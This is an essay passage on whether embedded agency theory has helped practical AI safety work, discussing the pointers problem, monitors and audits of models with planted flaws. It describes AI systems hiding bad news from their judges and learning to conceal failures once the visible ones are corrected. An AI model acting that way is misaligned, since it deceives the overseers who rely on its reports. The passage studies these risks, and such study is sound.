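Sceptics object that the theory of embedded agency has guided little practical safety work, and the record mostly supports them. De Blanc tested a method for ontological crises on a corridor of five cells. Logical inductors are far too slow to use. Lindsey cites recent incidents and measurements of real models as the reasons for changing the team's priorities. Engineers could have built monitors and text translators without reading about Emmy or AIXI.

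Defenders answer that practical methods face the same problems whether or not their designers recognise them. Wentworth calls the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI, including with present-day methods, except for systems that purely imitate people. Any system that learns from human judgements has to treat them as being about something, and if its designer never decides what, the system may please its judges by hiding bad news. Demski and Garrabrant offer their survey mainly as a way to clear up confusion about what agents are.

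This is a reasonable defence of asking the questions, but it doesn't show that the theory has answered them. The research on inattentive drivers is a better example of theory leading to a usable method, since it turned a mathematical account of limited planners into a program. But that account came from cognitive science and assumes the agent is separate from its environment.

The disagreement is partly about what future systems will be like. If people can still recognise failures after they happen, engineers can correct them one by one, and a general theory adds little. If systems come to understand their situation much better than their overseers do, some failures will look like successes, and correcting the visible ones may train a system to hide the rest.

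Researchers can already test a small version of the second case by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. In one such test, automated auditors did better with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' text descriptions than without them, and could find the flaw even without seeing the data that had produced it. These tests cover only flaws that somebody thought to plant.
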